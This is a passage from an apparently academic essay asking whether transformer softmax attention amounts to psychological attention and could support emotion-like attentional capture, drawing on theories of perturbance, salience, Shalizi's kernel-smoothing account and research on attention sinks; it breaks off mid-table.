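The philosopher Aaron Sloman was interested in states in which a person decides to stop thinking about something but the thought comes back anyway. Sloman and Monica Croucher developed the idea in 1981 and called such a state "emotion". Luc Beaudoin renamed it *perturbance* in 1994 to avoid arguments about what "emotion" should mean. *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) defines perturbance as a partial or total loss of control of attention.

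Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, start from the design of an agent that has many motives and lives in a world it can only partly predict. New motives keep arising, and the agent can deliberate about only a few at once. It therefore needs a quick estimate of how important and urgent each motive is, which they call the motive's *insistence*, and a filter that lets a motive through to deliberation only if its insistence exceeds a threshold. If a hungry robot comes across a rare source of energy, the motive to approach it would ordinarily get through the filter. But if something is attacking the robot, the threshold goes up, and the robot may not even register that it wants the energy.

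The estimate of insistence has to be rough, because a careful one would use up the deliberation that the filter exists to protect. A rough estimate will sometimes be wrong, so a motive can get through even though the agent has already considered and rejected it. People, unlike most animals, can also monitor and direct their own deliberation to some extent, for example by deciding to leave a worry until the evening. A person is in a state of perturbance when the worry tends to break through despite such a decision. Because perturbance is a tendency, a bereaved surgeon who thinks only of the patient during a two-hour operation is still in this state if thoughts of loss would return as soon as the surgeon's attention was free.

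Perturbance can arise in an agent without anyone designing it in. Sloman and Croucher compared it to thrashing, which happens when a computer has too many tasks for its resources and slows down. They expected future robots to have human-like emotional states in the same way, as a by-product of other mechanisms. Their argument assumes that an agent's capacity to deliberate is limited, which may not be true of a machine that processes everything in parallel.

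In *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, a reply to the 1996 paper, the philosopher Dan Lloyd gives an everyday example. He was puzzling over what to write while his one-year-old daughter opened and closed a cabinet door nearby. The paper had set him thinking about bereavement. He felt a pang of love for her and got no further with the paper. Perturbance can also last for months, as in grief or in limerence, the obsessive early phase of romantic love. Beaudoin and colleagues quote a diarist who complains that every thought winds back to the same person. Such long episodes fit badly with theories that limit emotions to a few minutes or hours.

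Beaudoin and colleagues accept that something can be very insistent without being important or urgent, or prompting any action. They give a tune stuck in the head as an extreme example. Perturbance therefore includes some states that few people would call emotions.

### Patterns of salience, and capture and consumption

In a 1987 book on the rationality of emotion, Ronald de Sousa described emotions as patterns of salience. In the passage quoted in *Emotion and attention* (Mitchell, 2022), these patterns cover what a person attends to, which questions they pursue and how they draw conclusions. For example, two people might each find a restaurant receipt in a partner's coat. One throws it away. The other, who is jealous, notices that it is for two, starts counting the partner's late evenings, and hears an ordinary answer as an evasion. Both saw the receipt equally well. On de Sousa's view,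 the jealousy lies in the whole pattern of what stands out and what seems to follow from it.

Michael Brady's *Emotional Insight* (2013) gives attention an even larger role. Brady divides an emotion into two stages, saying that emotions "capture and consume" attention (quoted in Monteleone's review of the book). In the first stage, a fast and undiscriminating appraisal turns the person towards a possible danger or insult. In the second, attention stays there, which Brady thinks serves to check the appraisal. A person afraid of a lion looks at it and notices the claws and teeth. These are the real reasons for thinking the lion dangerous, and the fear only stood in for them until the person looked. By holding the person's attention, the fear has led them to understand why the lion is dangerous.

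Monteleone agrees that emotions capture and consume attention, but doubts that they do so to produce understanding. When someone honks at a dangerous driver, the driver often gets angry, which serves to shift the blame. An angry person is also more likely to notice evidence of wrongdoing and may build an ingenious case against the other side. Brady regards such rationalising as a second-best outcome of a sincere search for reasons. Monteleone's objection seems right, since the driver may have no interest in the truth. But Brady and Monteleone agree that an emotion changes how people reason about its object, as well as how long they attend to it.

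### Five conditions for emotional capture

Together, these theories supply five conditions for emotional capture. The item must bear on one of the system's own concerns. It must take priority whether or not the current task calls for it, and other processing must give way. It must hold attention until the matter is settled. Memory, inference and readiness to act must change together. None of the theorists requires all five conditions, and some would object to at least one.

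Frijda holds that any emotion requires relevance to a concern. He and his colleagues write that without it there is no motive and no change in readiness. Simon also ties emotion to needs or goals, as do Oatley and Johnson-Laird. The smoke line meets Frijda's condition for a reader who wants nobody to be hurt. The tune stuck in the head fails it, however hard it is to get rid of, because nothing the person cares about depends on the tune. A smoke detector responds to smoke and may keep sounding until the air clears, but it also fails the condition because the concern belongs to the people who installed it.

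The requirement that attention be captured independently of the task comes from Simon, who starts from the fact that hunger, fear or a sudden movement can interrupt people for reasons unrelated to what they are doing. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's example of someone watching television alone in an empty house who hears a door open meets this condition. A night watchman who turns towards the same sound does not meet it, because listening for doors is his job, so his turning is not evidence of fear even if he is afraid. Sloman's version is stricter, since it requires a perturbing thought to keep its priority even when the person has decided to postpone it.

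Many emotions arise from the task itself. Oatley and Johnson-Laird associate anger with the frustration of an active plan and happiness with progress towards a goal, so a person can get angry at a recipe while trying to cook it. The condition that a stimulus be irrelevant to the task therefore applies to capture, not to emotion in general. It is mainly useful as evidence of capture, like Theeuwes's rule that a distractor should never be the target.

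The theories of Simon, Frijda and Brady all include displacement of other processing, and Lloyd's abandoned paper is a clear case of it. Simon also gives an example in which practice removes the displacement. An unskilled cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, while a practised one can steer and talk at the same time. The practised cyclist still processes the potholes, but this no longer displaces anything. Simon's theory recognises only interruption, whereas Beaudoin and colleagues recognise that a motive can also use up some of a person's capacity, or make their thinking slower, more careful or more concrete, without stopping it. An observer should therefore look for changes in how someone does the task as well as interruptions.

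Persistence, the condition that attention stays on or returns to a matter until it is settled, has the widest support. Oatley and Johnson-Laird, Frijda, Brady and Sloman all include it, though Simon's theory doesn't require it. Someone who takes a phone call in the middle of a quarrel and then resumes the quarrel meets the condition. A driver who glances at a wrecked car and has forgotten it by the next junction does not, because the driver stopped thinking about it without learning whether anyone was hurt. "Until the matter is settled" is only approximate, since some people go on making reproaches after an apology. People also give up on things they never settle, which is why Oatley and Johnson-Laird add "or abandoned".

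De Sousa's patterns of salience have a breadth that a mere shift of gaze lacks. Oatley and Johnson-Laird take breadth furthest, measuring the intensity of an emotion by how much of the system is in the same mode. Beaudoin and colleagues' design includes alarms, which are signals that have effects throughout the mind and might make a person more vigilant or change how abstractly they think. The emphasis on readiness to act comes mainly from Frijda, and the emphasis on memory comes from the work on grief, in which memories of the dead person and motives concerning that person return together. A trained soldier's response to approaching aircraft meets the condition if the sound brings back the drill, makes an ambiguous shape look hostile and prepares the body to take cover. A flashing advertisement on a web page does not meet it, because the reader looks at the advertisement and loses their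 place in a sentence but remembers, concludes and intends the same things as before.

### Emotions that let go of their object

Mitchell argues that philosophers have generalised too freely from fear. In his example, a barking Alsatian charges at someone walking in a park. The dog seizes the walker's attention and keeps it for as long as the danger lasts, as capture and consumption would predict. Mitchell accepts that other emotions also typically begin with capture, but he argues that what attention does next varies between emotions. Disgust turns attention away from its object. Boredom lets it drift, so that someone at a dull talk studies the paint on the ceiling. Happiness widens it. A person who reads wonderful news while sitting with friends begins to enjoy the conversation more and to look forward to the rest of the day.

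Brady answers the case of happiness by distinguishing the attention that constitutes an emotion, which is directed at the emotion's object, from attention that results from the emotion and may be directed at anything. On this account, attending to the good news is part of being happy, and attending to the friends is a later effect. Capture and consumption would then hold for happiness as well.

Mitchell replies that the distinction does not help with disgust or boredom. Turning away from rotten meat is how a disgusted person attends to it, or declines to, during the disgust rather than as a later effect. In boredom, attention scatters and may not settle on anything else, so the supposed consequence has no new object. He also rejects the simpler proposal that unpleasant emotions narrow attention and pleasant ones widen it. Disgust and boredom are unpleasant but do not narrow attention, while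 admiration is pleasant and can keep a person looking at one painting for a long time.

In his own explanation, each emotion responds to a certain kind of situation and is useful for something, and attention works in whatever way helps with that. He means "useful" in the ordinary sense and makes no claim about evolution.

| Emotion | Responds to | Useful for | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
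| Fear | Immediate danger | Avoiding harm | Fixes on the threat |
| Anxiety | Possible, often vague harm | Spotting and avoiding it | Keeps watch for threats |
| Disgust | A contaminant too close by | Getting away from it | Turns away quickly |
| Anger | An offence | Obtaining redress | Narrows to the offender's weaknesses and ways to hit back |
| Sadness | A personal loss | Coming to terms with it | Keeps returning to what is lost |
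| Happiness | Progress towards a goal | Finding more that is good | Widens, with the good news still partly in view |
| Boredom | Something that lacks interest | Finding something better | Drifts |
| Admiration | Excellence | Appreciating it fully | Explores both the details and the whole |

The explanation is weaker than the counterexamples. Much of the evidence is everyday description, and Mitchell has some freedom to choose a use for each emotion that fits the effect on attention he wants to explain. He calls his account of boredom somewhat speculative. For sadness, he mentions a rival view that it promotes inaction, which would suggest a different effect on attention. The experimental evidence on pleasant states is also unsettled. Researchers dispute whether pleasantness or the strength of an urge determines how broadly people attend, as Goodhew, Denniston and colleagues explain in *A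 registered conceptual replication and extension of Gable and Harmon-Jones (2008)*. In the 2008 experiment, pictures of desserts narrowed attention compared with pictures of rocks, but wanting a dessert, even if pleasant, isn't much like being happy about good news.

Disgust still counts against Brady, and it requires a change to the fourth condition. The concern must continue to control what the person does, and attention to the object is only one form of that control. A diner who finds a maggot looks away from the plate at once, but also pushes it aside, refuses the next course and wants it out of the room. Frijda's control precedence covers this case because a disgusted person wants distance from the object. A disgusting thought is even closer to the original condition, because the person turns away from it mentally but it comes back if it is intrusive.

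Happiness and boredom are harder to fit to the five conditions. The person with the good news can go on talking to friends, and Oatley and Johnson-Laird list the effect of happiness as continuing with the current plan. In boredom, the task fails to hold the person's attention, and it is unclear whether anything captured it in the first place. Neither emotion needs to displace much. The five conditions therefore describe fear, anger, grief and (with the change) disgust better than they describe emotion as a whole, and a system whose attention nothing could capture might still have a state like contentment.

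### Why an emotional thought keeps its hold

Grief raises a different problem about persistence, because a death never stops being a reason to grieve. Peet and Pitcovski, in *Emotion, Attention, and Reason* (2024), ask why emotions such as sadness and anger fade when the reasons for them remain. They argue that as time passes, a bereaved person has more and more practical reasons to attend to other parts of life, and so should think of the dead person less often, which means grieving less often. On their view, someone who can't let go can be criticized for what they keep thinking about, but not for the grief itself.

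Vazard, in *Attending With Feeling* (2026), objects that a thought gives someone a reason for emotion only if the person is sensitive to it. A dead friend's name on an old envelope may occupy one person for a second and another for the whole afternoon. According to the paper's conference abstract, such thoughts capture and hold attention because they affect the person emotionally. On this view, sadness responds to thoughts the person already has, but it is also a way of taking a loss as something that calls for attention, and so it helps to keep those thoughts in mind.

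Which thoughts have this power depends on what Vazard calls a person's sensibilities, a lasting order of concerns, interests and cares shaped by their history. The idea draws on the philosopher Wayne Wu, who describes attention as guidance in action. People constantly face more inputs than they can act on, and their sensibilities bias which ones they select. Vazard concludes that people are responsible mainly for cultivating these sensibilities over the long term, and less for suppressing particular thoughts or feelings.

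If Vazard is right, it matters why a thought persists. A jingle that the radio plays every hour comes to mind every hour, but it isn't holding the listener's attention if it goes away as soon as the radio is off. Grief usually persists after reminders are removed. If a concern is holding someone's attention, that hold should also weaken when the concern no longer applies, as when a reader worried about the smoke learns that everyone is safely outside. An observer could check whether the thought persists without reminders and whether its hold weakens in this way, though some attentional priority may remain, as it did for the once-rewarded colours in Anderson and colleagues' experiment.

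### Theories that do not need capture

Some theorists treat effects on attention as something emotions usually have, not as part of what emotions are. William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body. A pounding heart may well be distracting, but on his view someone who felt the bodily changes of fear and calmly went on proofreading would still be afraid. Simon doubted, in a footnote, that his own theory explained the intense emotion people can feel while listening to music, since that emotion does not come from an interruption.

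Psychological constructionists, such as James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett, hold that people build emotional episodes from more general ingredients, including pleasantness, arousal and learned concepts. On this view, there is no separate fear mechanism that captures attention. Beaudoin and colleagues note that constructionists keep the idea of an emotional episode but deny that "emotion" is a useful name for a control mechanism. Klaus Scherer's influential theory, which defines an emotion by coordinated changes in thought, motivation, expression, feeling and the body, also leaves out perturbance. In *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, Beaudoin recalls asking Scherer at a conference whether the attentional side of emotion was important, and says Scherer seemed to think it was not.

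On these theories, a lack of attentional capture would not rule out emotion in a person, an animal or a machine. Capture would not be enough to establish emotion either, because on James's view a system that met all five conditions but had no body to feel would have no emotions.

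## Whether softmax attention is attention in the psychological sense

The strongest claim about softmax attention is that it is psychological attention, so that a head attends to the smoke whenever it gives the word "smoke" a large weight. A weaker claim is that softmax attention could help a larger system attend, even if it attends to nothing by itself. One could also reject both claims and hold that the two kinds of attention share only a name.

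Critics usually target the claim that softmax attention is identical to attention in the psychological sense. But softmax attention could differ from psychological attention in every respect they mention and still be part of what makes a system attentive. The entry on attention in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that psychologists who connect attention with a mechanism may mean either that attention is the mechanism or that attention results from it. The entry draws the same distinction for resources, using the example of a car, which runs on petrol but is not petrol. Listing the differences between cars and petrol would not show that cars can run without petrol.

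The part also doesn't have to resemble anything in a human brain. Wu points out in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* that researchers attribute attention to bees because bees can respond selectively to one location. Bees have no neocortex, where researchers have mostly looked for the neural basis of attention in primates.

The modest claim still needs its own support. The architecture provides some, since the smoke line can change the model's reply only through attention heads, but the same is true of the oil and the onions. Everything a person sees likewise passes through the optic nerve, yet nobody would say that the optic nerve attends. Softmax attention is a better candidate for attention than the optic nerve only if it varies what it passes on in a way that amounts to selecting, and some critics deny that it does.

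### The case for a mere shared name

In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the psychologist Anna Nobre regard "attention" as one of many words that AI has taken from the sciences of the mind. They explain that researchers in a new science make discoveries faster than they can coin words for them, so they borrow words from neighbouring fields. Some borrowed words lose their old associations. "Alcohol", for example, comes from the Arabic for a fine metallic powder used as eyeliner. Alchemists came to use it for any refined essence, and chemists now use it for a class of compounds. Floridi and Nobre believe that "attention" has kept its psychological associations and encourages people to see minds in machines.

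They describe attention in psychology as prioritising the signals relevant to guiding behaviour in the current context. They then compare Wikipedia's definitions of the psychological and machine-learning terms, and conclude that the word is a case of polysemy, "if not of homonymy". A polysemous word has several distantly related meanings, like "table" for a piece of furniture and for rows of data. Homonyms are separate words that happen to look or sound the same, like the bank of a river and the bank that lends money.

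On these definitions, "attention" can't be a homonym, because Bengio chose the word for the mechanism's resemblance to the way a translator looks back at the source text. The word is more plausibly polysemous, but that is a fact about the word, and softmax attention could still be a part of attention. Two encyclopedia definitions are also weak evidence for Floridi and Nobre's view that the similarities are negligible. They themselves describe psychological attention as giving priority to what is relevant in context, which is not obviously very different from comparing queries with keys.

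The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a more exact case. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, recalls reading the original transformer paper several times and following the mathematics without grasping what "attention" was supposed to be doing. It made sense to him once he recognised it as *kernel smoothing*, a method that E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson published independently in 1964. Suppose the value of some quantity $y$ is known at the points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and someone wants to estimate it at a new point $z$. The method averages the known values, giving more weight to points that resemble the new one:

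$$\hat y(z)=\frac{K(z,x_1)\,y_1+\dots+K(z,x_n)\,y_n}{K(z,x_1)+\dots+K(z,x_n)}$$

The function $K$, called the kernel, measures resemblance and is never negative. An estate agent could price a house this way. If three similar houses sold for 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000, and their resemblance to the new house is 6, 3 and 1, then the estimate is

$$\frac{6\times 200{,}000+3\times 300{,}000+1\times 400{,}000}{10}=250{,}000$$

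To get softmax attention, let $z$ be the running vector at the position that is receiving information, let $x_i$ be the running vectors it can draw on, and let $y_i$ be their value vectors. Then choose the kernel

$$K(z,x_i)=\exp\!\left(\frac{zW^Q\cdot x_iW^K}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Each $K(z,x_i)$ divided by the denominator is now an attention weight, and the estimate $\hat y(z)$ is the head's output. A layer with 128 heads does 128 such smoothings, each with its own kernel. Shalizi credits a 2019 paper by Tsai and colleagues with publishing the equivalence first. He adds that the equivalence doesn't diminish the engineering achievement, since people had worked on kernel methods for years without producing anything like a modern language model.

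The equivalence is exact, but it describes a calculation and does not show what the calculation is for. Neuroscientists also describe attention with simple arithmetic. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, summarises a model in which attending to blue multiplies the activity of neurons that respond strongly to blue and reduces the activity of neurons that prefer other colours. This model also weights by similarity, and neuroscientists do not conclude from it that people do not attend to colours.

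"Similarity" also only loosely describes what the transformer's kernel measures. An ordinary kernel is largest when the two points are identical. The transformer's kernel first multiplies them by different matrices, so a vector's best match can be very different from it. For example, the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 responded to a mismatch when it gave extra weight from a country's name to the one city outside that country. Training determines what counts as a match for each head, which can be any relation the two matrices can express.

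### Selection and the state of the system

Shalizi calls the name "attention" at best a joke, for two reasons. Softmax attention gives some weight to every available item, so it lacks the selectivity of human attention. It also depends only on the resemblance between vectors, whereas what a person attends to depends on their current state.

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, but they can be negligible. Suppose "smoke" scores 10 in some head and the other 499 tokens of the recipe score 0. "Smoke" then gets about 98% of the weight, and the other tokens have almost no effect on the head's output unless their value vectors are very long. If "smoke" scores 5 instead, it gets only about 23%, and the output is mostly an average of the other tokens' value vectors. So softmax can select sharply or hardly at all, depending on the scores.

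Human selection is not all-or-none either. In experiments from the 1950s, people heard a different stream of speech in each ear and repeated one of them aloud. They could report little of the other stream, but some noticed when it contained their own name. Anne Treisman proposed in 1964 that the mind weakens unattended speech but doesn't block it, and Zhao and colleagues compare this with the small weights in a softmax. *Attention as a Unitary Concept* also allows that selection may be graded. If people can attend to one stream while still processing a little of the other, then a weight of 0.00004 on "flour" can't rule out attention in a machine.

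The objection about the system's state fails for a different reason. The model computes the query from the running vector at the current position, which reflects the earlier text. Suppose the user puts a recipe first and a request after it. Later tokens cannot change earlier vectors, so the recipe's keys and values are the same whether the request is to correct the spelling or to count the ingredients. If a head gives more weight to "two tablespoons" while the model writes its reply to the counting request, the difference can only come from the query, and so from the state the request put the model in.

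This example also counts against the contrast Zhao and colleagues draw between people, who combine stimulus-driven (*bottom-up*) and goal-directed (*top-down*) attention, and transformers, whose allocation of attention they say comes purely from past learning. Past learning fixes the matrices, but the attention weights also depend on the request, as top-down attention depends on instructions in an experiment. Gros (2025) draws a different contrast in *From generative AI to the brain*. Neuroscientists usually study how top-down signals affect the senses separately from how the brain produces them, but a transformer has no such division, because engineers train the whole network together and queries and keys both come from the same running vectors. Gros also suggests that bottom-up attention in the brain could be a variant of the transformer's operation with a smaller range.

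Part of Shalizi's objection still holds. A hungry person looks at a sandwich differently from someone who has just eaten, even if the sandwich and the instructions are the same. A language model with fixed parameters computes the same attention weights whenever it is given the same text, so it has no counterpart to hunger that could vary while the text stays the same. Its state can include the task, the topic and the tone of the conversation, but we can't tell from the formula for attention weights whether it also includes anything that deserves to be called a concern.

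Shalizi sees the name "attention" as an example of what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called *wishful mnemonics*. In his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", McDermott criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. As Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains, the mistake is to use such a name without evidence that the part does what the name suggests. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND can easily believe that the program understands.

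One way to avoid drawing conclusions from the word "attention" alone is to rename the operation and see which conclusions still follow. "The model's attention was on the smoke, so the smoke had alarmed it" sounds like a reasonable inference, but it no longer does if "the model's attention was on" becomes "the model's kernel smoothing gave a large weight to". Under either name, the operation passes on more from some places than from others, in proportions that change with the task. Those facts support the claim that it could be a part of attention in the psychological sense.

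Some evidence also suggests that the likeness extends to behaviour. *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, a 2023 study, compared people's eye movements with the attention weights of transformers. According to its discussion section, the weights of models trained to answer questions about a passage helped to explain how people distributed their attention when they read with the same aim, although the models had never received eye-tracking data. The weights of models trained only to predict words from their context helped to explain where people looked when they read without knowing the question.

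This match would be surprising if the two kinds of attention shared only a name. It is weaker evidence that they work alike, since anything that picks out the words relevant to a question will tend to pick out the same words. *Through the Looking Glass*, a recent review of eye tracking and language models, calls the comparison useful but "cognitively hazardous" if taken literally, and notes that the match varies between architectures and between layers. Eye movements also depend on things that have no equivalent in a transformer, such as the small area of sharp vision that forces readers to move their eyes.

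### What different theories would count as attending

Whether a transformer attends depends on what attention is, which philosophers and psychologists disagree about. Wu's account is the easiest to apply to a machine. He starts from William James's remark that the mind withdraws from some things to deal effectively with others. He defends one part of it as a sufficient condition for attention, namely that a subject who selects something to guide a response is attending to it. Wu argues that experimenters already rely on this condition when they get people to attend to one stream of speech by asking them to repeat it, because nobody can repeat it without selecting it.

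Suppose a user gives a model a recipe and asks how much oil it needs, and the model answers "two tablespoons". The model has used one line of the recipe to guide its answer. If the model counts as a subject, and if this selection counts as mental, it has attended to the line about oil. Attention weights help explain how the model made the selection, but they are not part of that description. Wu (2025) makes this distinction in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, writing that attention "is not an explainer" but the thing to explain. On this account, a single head would not be attending, just as the light-sensitive cells of the eye do not attend when they respond to some wavelengths and not others.

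Not every device meets the condition. Wu thinks that attention solves the "many many problem", in which an agent faces many things it could respond to and many ways of responding. A smoke detector doesn't face this problem, because it has only one thing to respond to and one response. But a language model given a recipe has hundreds of tokens to draw on and very many possible replies.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, Wu also holds that when something salient captures a person's attention, they become in some way ready to act on it. That brings capture close to Frijda's readiness for action. On this view, the smoke line would capture a model's attention only if the model began to prepare some response to the smoke. A large weight on the line in a head that was checking punctuation would not be enough. Some philosophers think Wu ties attention too closely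 to action. Sebastian Watzl, for instance, argues that people can do habitual things inattentively even when they have to pick out a target. If he is right, a model that had learned to answer any mention of smoke with the fire service's number might be doing it without attention.

Watzl's own theory is that attention is the activity of ordering mental states by priority. In The Brains Blog's *Structures of the Mind*, he compares the mind to a newspaper. Thoughts, perceptions, feelings and urges are the stories, and attention is the layout that puts one on the front page and another in the small print. The ordering is always comparative, but its shape varies. It is "spiky" when one state comes before all the others, and flat when, for example, someone on holiday takes in the whole scene.

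Attention weights resemble such an ordering in that each is a share relative to the others, and they too can be spiky or flat. But Watzl's ordering is of a subject's mental states, such as seeing the smoke or worrying about the writer, whereas a head's weights order positions in a text. Each head also has its own ordering, so at the same position one may give most weight to the smoke and another to the last line break. Watzl thinks that someone could in principle build a mind with several unconnected systems of priority, but that it would lack the integration attention is supposed to provide.

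Attention heads are partly connected, because a layer adds all their outputs to the same running vector and later layers work from the result. To find attention in Watzl's sense, a researcher would have to look for an ordering across the whole model, in which, say, a concern about the smoke came before the aim of correcting commas. It would be hard to tell whether they had found one, because Watzl declines to define priority in terms of anything else. In a review of Watzl's *Structuring Mind*, Silins complains that without a fuller explanation, some readers will find it hard even to understand questions about how the priority relation works. He also doubts that people are prioritising anything when a sudden bang grabs their attention, which is the kind of case that matters for attentional capture.

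Christopher Mole denies that attention is any particular process. In *What is Attention?*, Mole and Henry compare it to haste, which is a way of doing things. People can do arithmetic or sew on a button hastily, but no single process occurs in all hasty activities and nowhere else. In his own version of the view, Mole compares attention to unison in an orchestra, which no single player produces. On this account, a person gives full attention to a task when none of the mental resources that could serve it are being used for something irrelevant.

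For Mole, a transformer would be attending to the proofreading if all the heads and feed-forward blocks that could help with it were doing so. It would therefore be a mistake to ask which component does the attending, and the component named "attention" has no special claim. Capture by the smoke line would be a loss of unison, in which parts that could have been finding errors processed the smoke line instead. Critics object that by this standard people hardly ever attend fully, and a transformer probably never would, since so many heads do routine work such as connecting the pieces of long words. Others object that a distracted person is still attending, only to the wrong thing.

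Mole and Henry think that one leading scientific theory, biased competition, fits their approach. In that theory, attending to an object means that it dominates its rivals throughout the brain, and winning in one system helps it win in others. Softmax attention contains a limited version of this, since any weight one token gains is lost by the rest. Heads in the same layer cannot affect each other's weights, so an item that dominates one head gets no help from this in the others. It can get help in later layers, if what the first head added to the running vectors leads later heads to favour the same item. Whether that happens depends on what a given model has learned.

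Some psychologists deny that there is one thing for all these theories to describe. In *There is no such thing as attention*, Britt Anderson (2011; not the Anderson of the rewarded-colour experiments) argues that psychologists treat attention as a cause when it is only a label for certain effects. He tests this by deleting the word and seeing whether the explanation loses anything. He applies the test to one of his own experiments, in which neurons fired more when a picture appeared at a likely time. He had described this as an effect of attention over time, but he had varied only how probable the picture was at each moment, and "attention" added nothing to that explanation. He stood by the argument ten years later.

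In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) propose that researchers stop using "attention" as the name of a mental or neural system. They list about a dozen abilities called attention, including searching for a target, doing two tasks at once and staying alert, and think one set of mechanisms is very unlikely to produce them all. They also complain that psychologists use "attention" both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. They would start with well-understood mechanisms, whether or not these exist for the sake of attention, and see which kinds of selectivity they produce.

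If sceptics are right that psychological attention is not a single thing, softmax attention cannot be identical to it. But softmax attention is the sort of starting point they recommend, because engineers can specify the mechanism completely and measure its effects. A sceptic would ask whether the smoke line made the model miss more spelling mistakes, whether it changed the order of the reply, and which components were responsible, rather than whether the line had the model's attention. Mole and Henry reply that failing to find a common process does not discredit the concept of attention, any more than it discredits the concept of haste. The practical advice is similar on both views, since neither allows an observer to infer attention from one component.

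### The argument from scarcity

Even if softmax attention can be a part of psychological attention, a transformer may have no use for emotional capture. Simon's theory of emotion as an interruption, together with the way transformers process text, suggests the following argument:

1. Emotion exists to reallocate scarce processing to urgent matters.
2. A transformer processes all the tokens in its input in parallel, so it has no scarce processing to reallocate.
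3. Emotional capture therefore has no work to do in a transformer.

The premise about emotion is plausible for a mind that works through its goals one at a time and might not notice a fire while busy with another task. Many psychologists similarly assume that attention is necessary because the brain can process only so much. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories on which attention would be useful even without that limit. In the 1970s, Ulric Neisser and colleagues found that people with enough training could do two attention-demanding tasks together with little interference. Neisser concluded that the limit often lies in the body, which cannot look in two directions at once or throw a ball and write with the same hand. Odmar Neumann and Alan Allport argued in 1987 that any agent has to be selective to keep to a coherent course of action, whether it is moving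 or solving a puzzle in its head.

Watzl goes further and, as Silins explains, thinks that prioritising serves to organise information, so a mind that can process more needs more attention. Silins cites the psychologist Gary Lupyan's remark that an earthworm does not need attention more than people do. These are theories of attention, but the point also applies to emotion. Someone who could perceive everything in a burning room at once would still have to decide whether to rescue the cat or leave, and fear could help them decide.

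The premise about transformers is true of the input. Zhao and colleagues conclude from it that attention in a transformer is a way of extracting relationships from a text and does not solve a problem of limited processing. The model processes the smoke line along with the rest of the text, whereas a busy person may miss an unexpected sight. The model can take in only a limited length of text, but in the basic arrangement Shalizi describes, it drops the oldest token when it reaches the limit, however important that token is.

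One reply is that the softmax makes attention scarce. Bengio spoke of a total budget of attention, and Lindsay explains that the weights have to represent relative importance because attention is a limited resource. If "smoke" gets 97% of a head's weight, only 3% is left for everything else, and that head can pass very little information about the commas to the current position.

Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, which limits each token's share of the weight but not the amount of computation. The computer does the same number of multiplications whether the weights are even or lopsided, and doubling every value vector would double what each share contributes without changing the total weight. Each head also has a separate total at every position, so a large weight in one head does not reduce the weight available in another. Suppose that in a layer of 128 heads, five give "smoke"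 a weight of 0.97 and the rest give it 0.002. Those five heads have almost no weight left for the recipe, but the average weight on "smoke" is only 0.04, and the other 123 heads can still be used for the proofreading. To produce anything like the displacement in emotional capture, "smoke" would have to take a large share of the weight in many of the heads that the proofreading needed.

A more serious shortage arises where the heads' outputs are combined. They all go into one running vector of fixed length, which at the last position has to hold whatever the model needs to choose the next token. Information about smoke could interfere with information about spelling there. Researchers would have to measure how much room the vector has and whether an alarming line takes up more of it than a dull one.

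The other reply looks at the output, which a language model produces one token at a time. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science retells the old story of a donkey that stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. An attention head could give each bale a weight of one half and pass on the average. But the donkey has to eat from one bale first, and a model that has to say both "Get out of the house" and "Add a comma after the flour" must start with one and delay the other, because it can't begin its reply with their average.

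At that point a transformer faces the same problem as Neumann and Allport's agents, and parallel processing does not remove it. The problem is milder for a chatbot than for an animal, because a reply can deal with the smoke in its first sentence and the commas in its second. It is more pressing for a model that acts through other software, where one command can make the next impossible. But needing to order actions does not imply needing emotion. A rule that put warnings before corrections, or a habit learned in training, could set the order without anything being at stake for the model.

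The argument also relies on an unstated premise, that a system will lack anything it has no use for. Sloman and Croucher rejected this for emotional states, which they expected to appear in robots as by-products, although their reasoning assumed limited capacity. Language models might acquire such states another way, by learning to predict text written by people. When frightened people write, they break off, repeat themselves and return to the danger. A model that represents how fear takes over someone's thoughts will predict such text better, so that representation is useful even if the model has processing capacity to spare. But a model could represent attentional capture in a writer while its own processing stayed on the task, just as a novelist can describe a character's panic without losing track of the plot.

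## Attention sinks

In language models, many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token from nearly every position in the text. This is the most conspicuous pattern in the attention weights, and it has little to do with what the text says, since the first token is usually the same marker, which the software puts in front of every text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, ran 170 prompts through Llama 3.1 405B and found that the first token received an average weight of at least 0.8 in 78% of the model's 16,128 heads. The figure was 46% in the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters.

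An *attention sink* is a token that receives large weights regardless of its content. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 while looking for an efficient way to run models on very long texts. They stored the keys and values of recent tokens only. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that the model's predictions collapsed when the first few tokens were no longer stored, and recovered when the researchers kept four of them. Full stops and line breaks can also be sinks, as can patches of plain background in models that process images. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a token is a sink only if its weight is both large and out of proportion to what the token contributes.

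An attention sink is the most obvious candidate for attentional capture in a transformer because, on a plot of attention weights, it looks as if it has captured the model's attention and holds it to the end of the text.

### A large weight that adds almost nothing

The four-token example can show what a sink does inside one head. "Smoke", "door", "flour" and "the" had scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. A start marker placed in front of them with a score of 5 adds $e^5 = 148.41$ to the total, raising it from 12.11 to 160.52.

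| Token | Score | Weight without the marker | Weight with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 5 | none | 0.92 |
| smoke | 2 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
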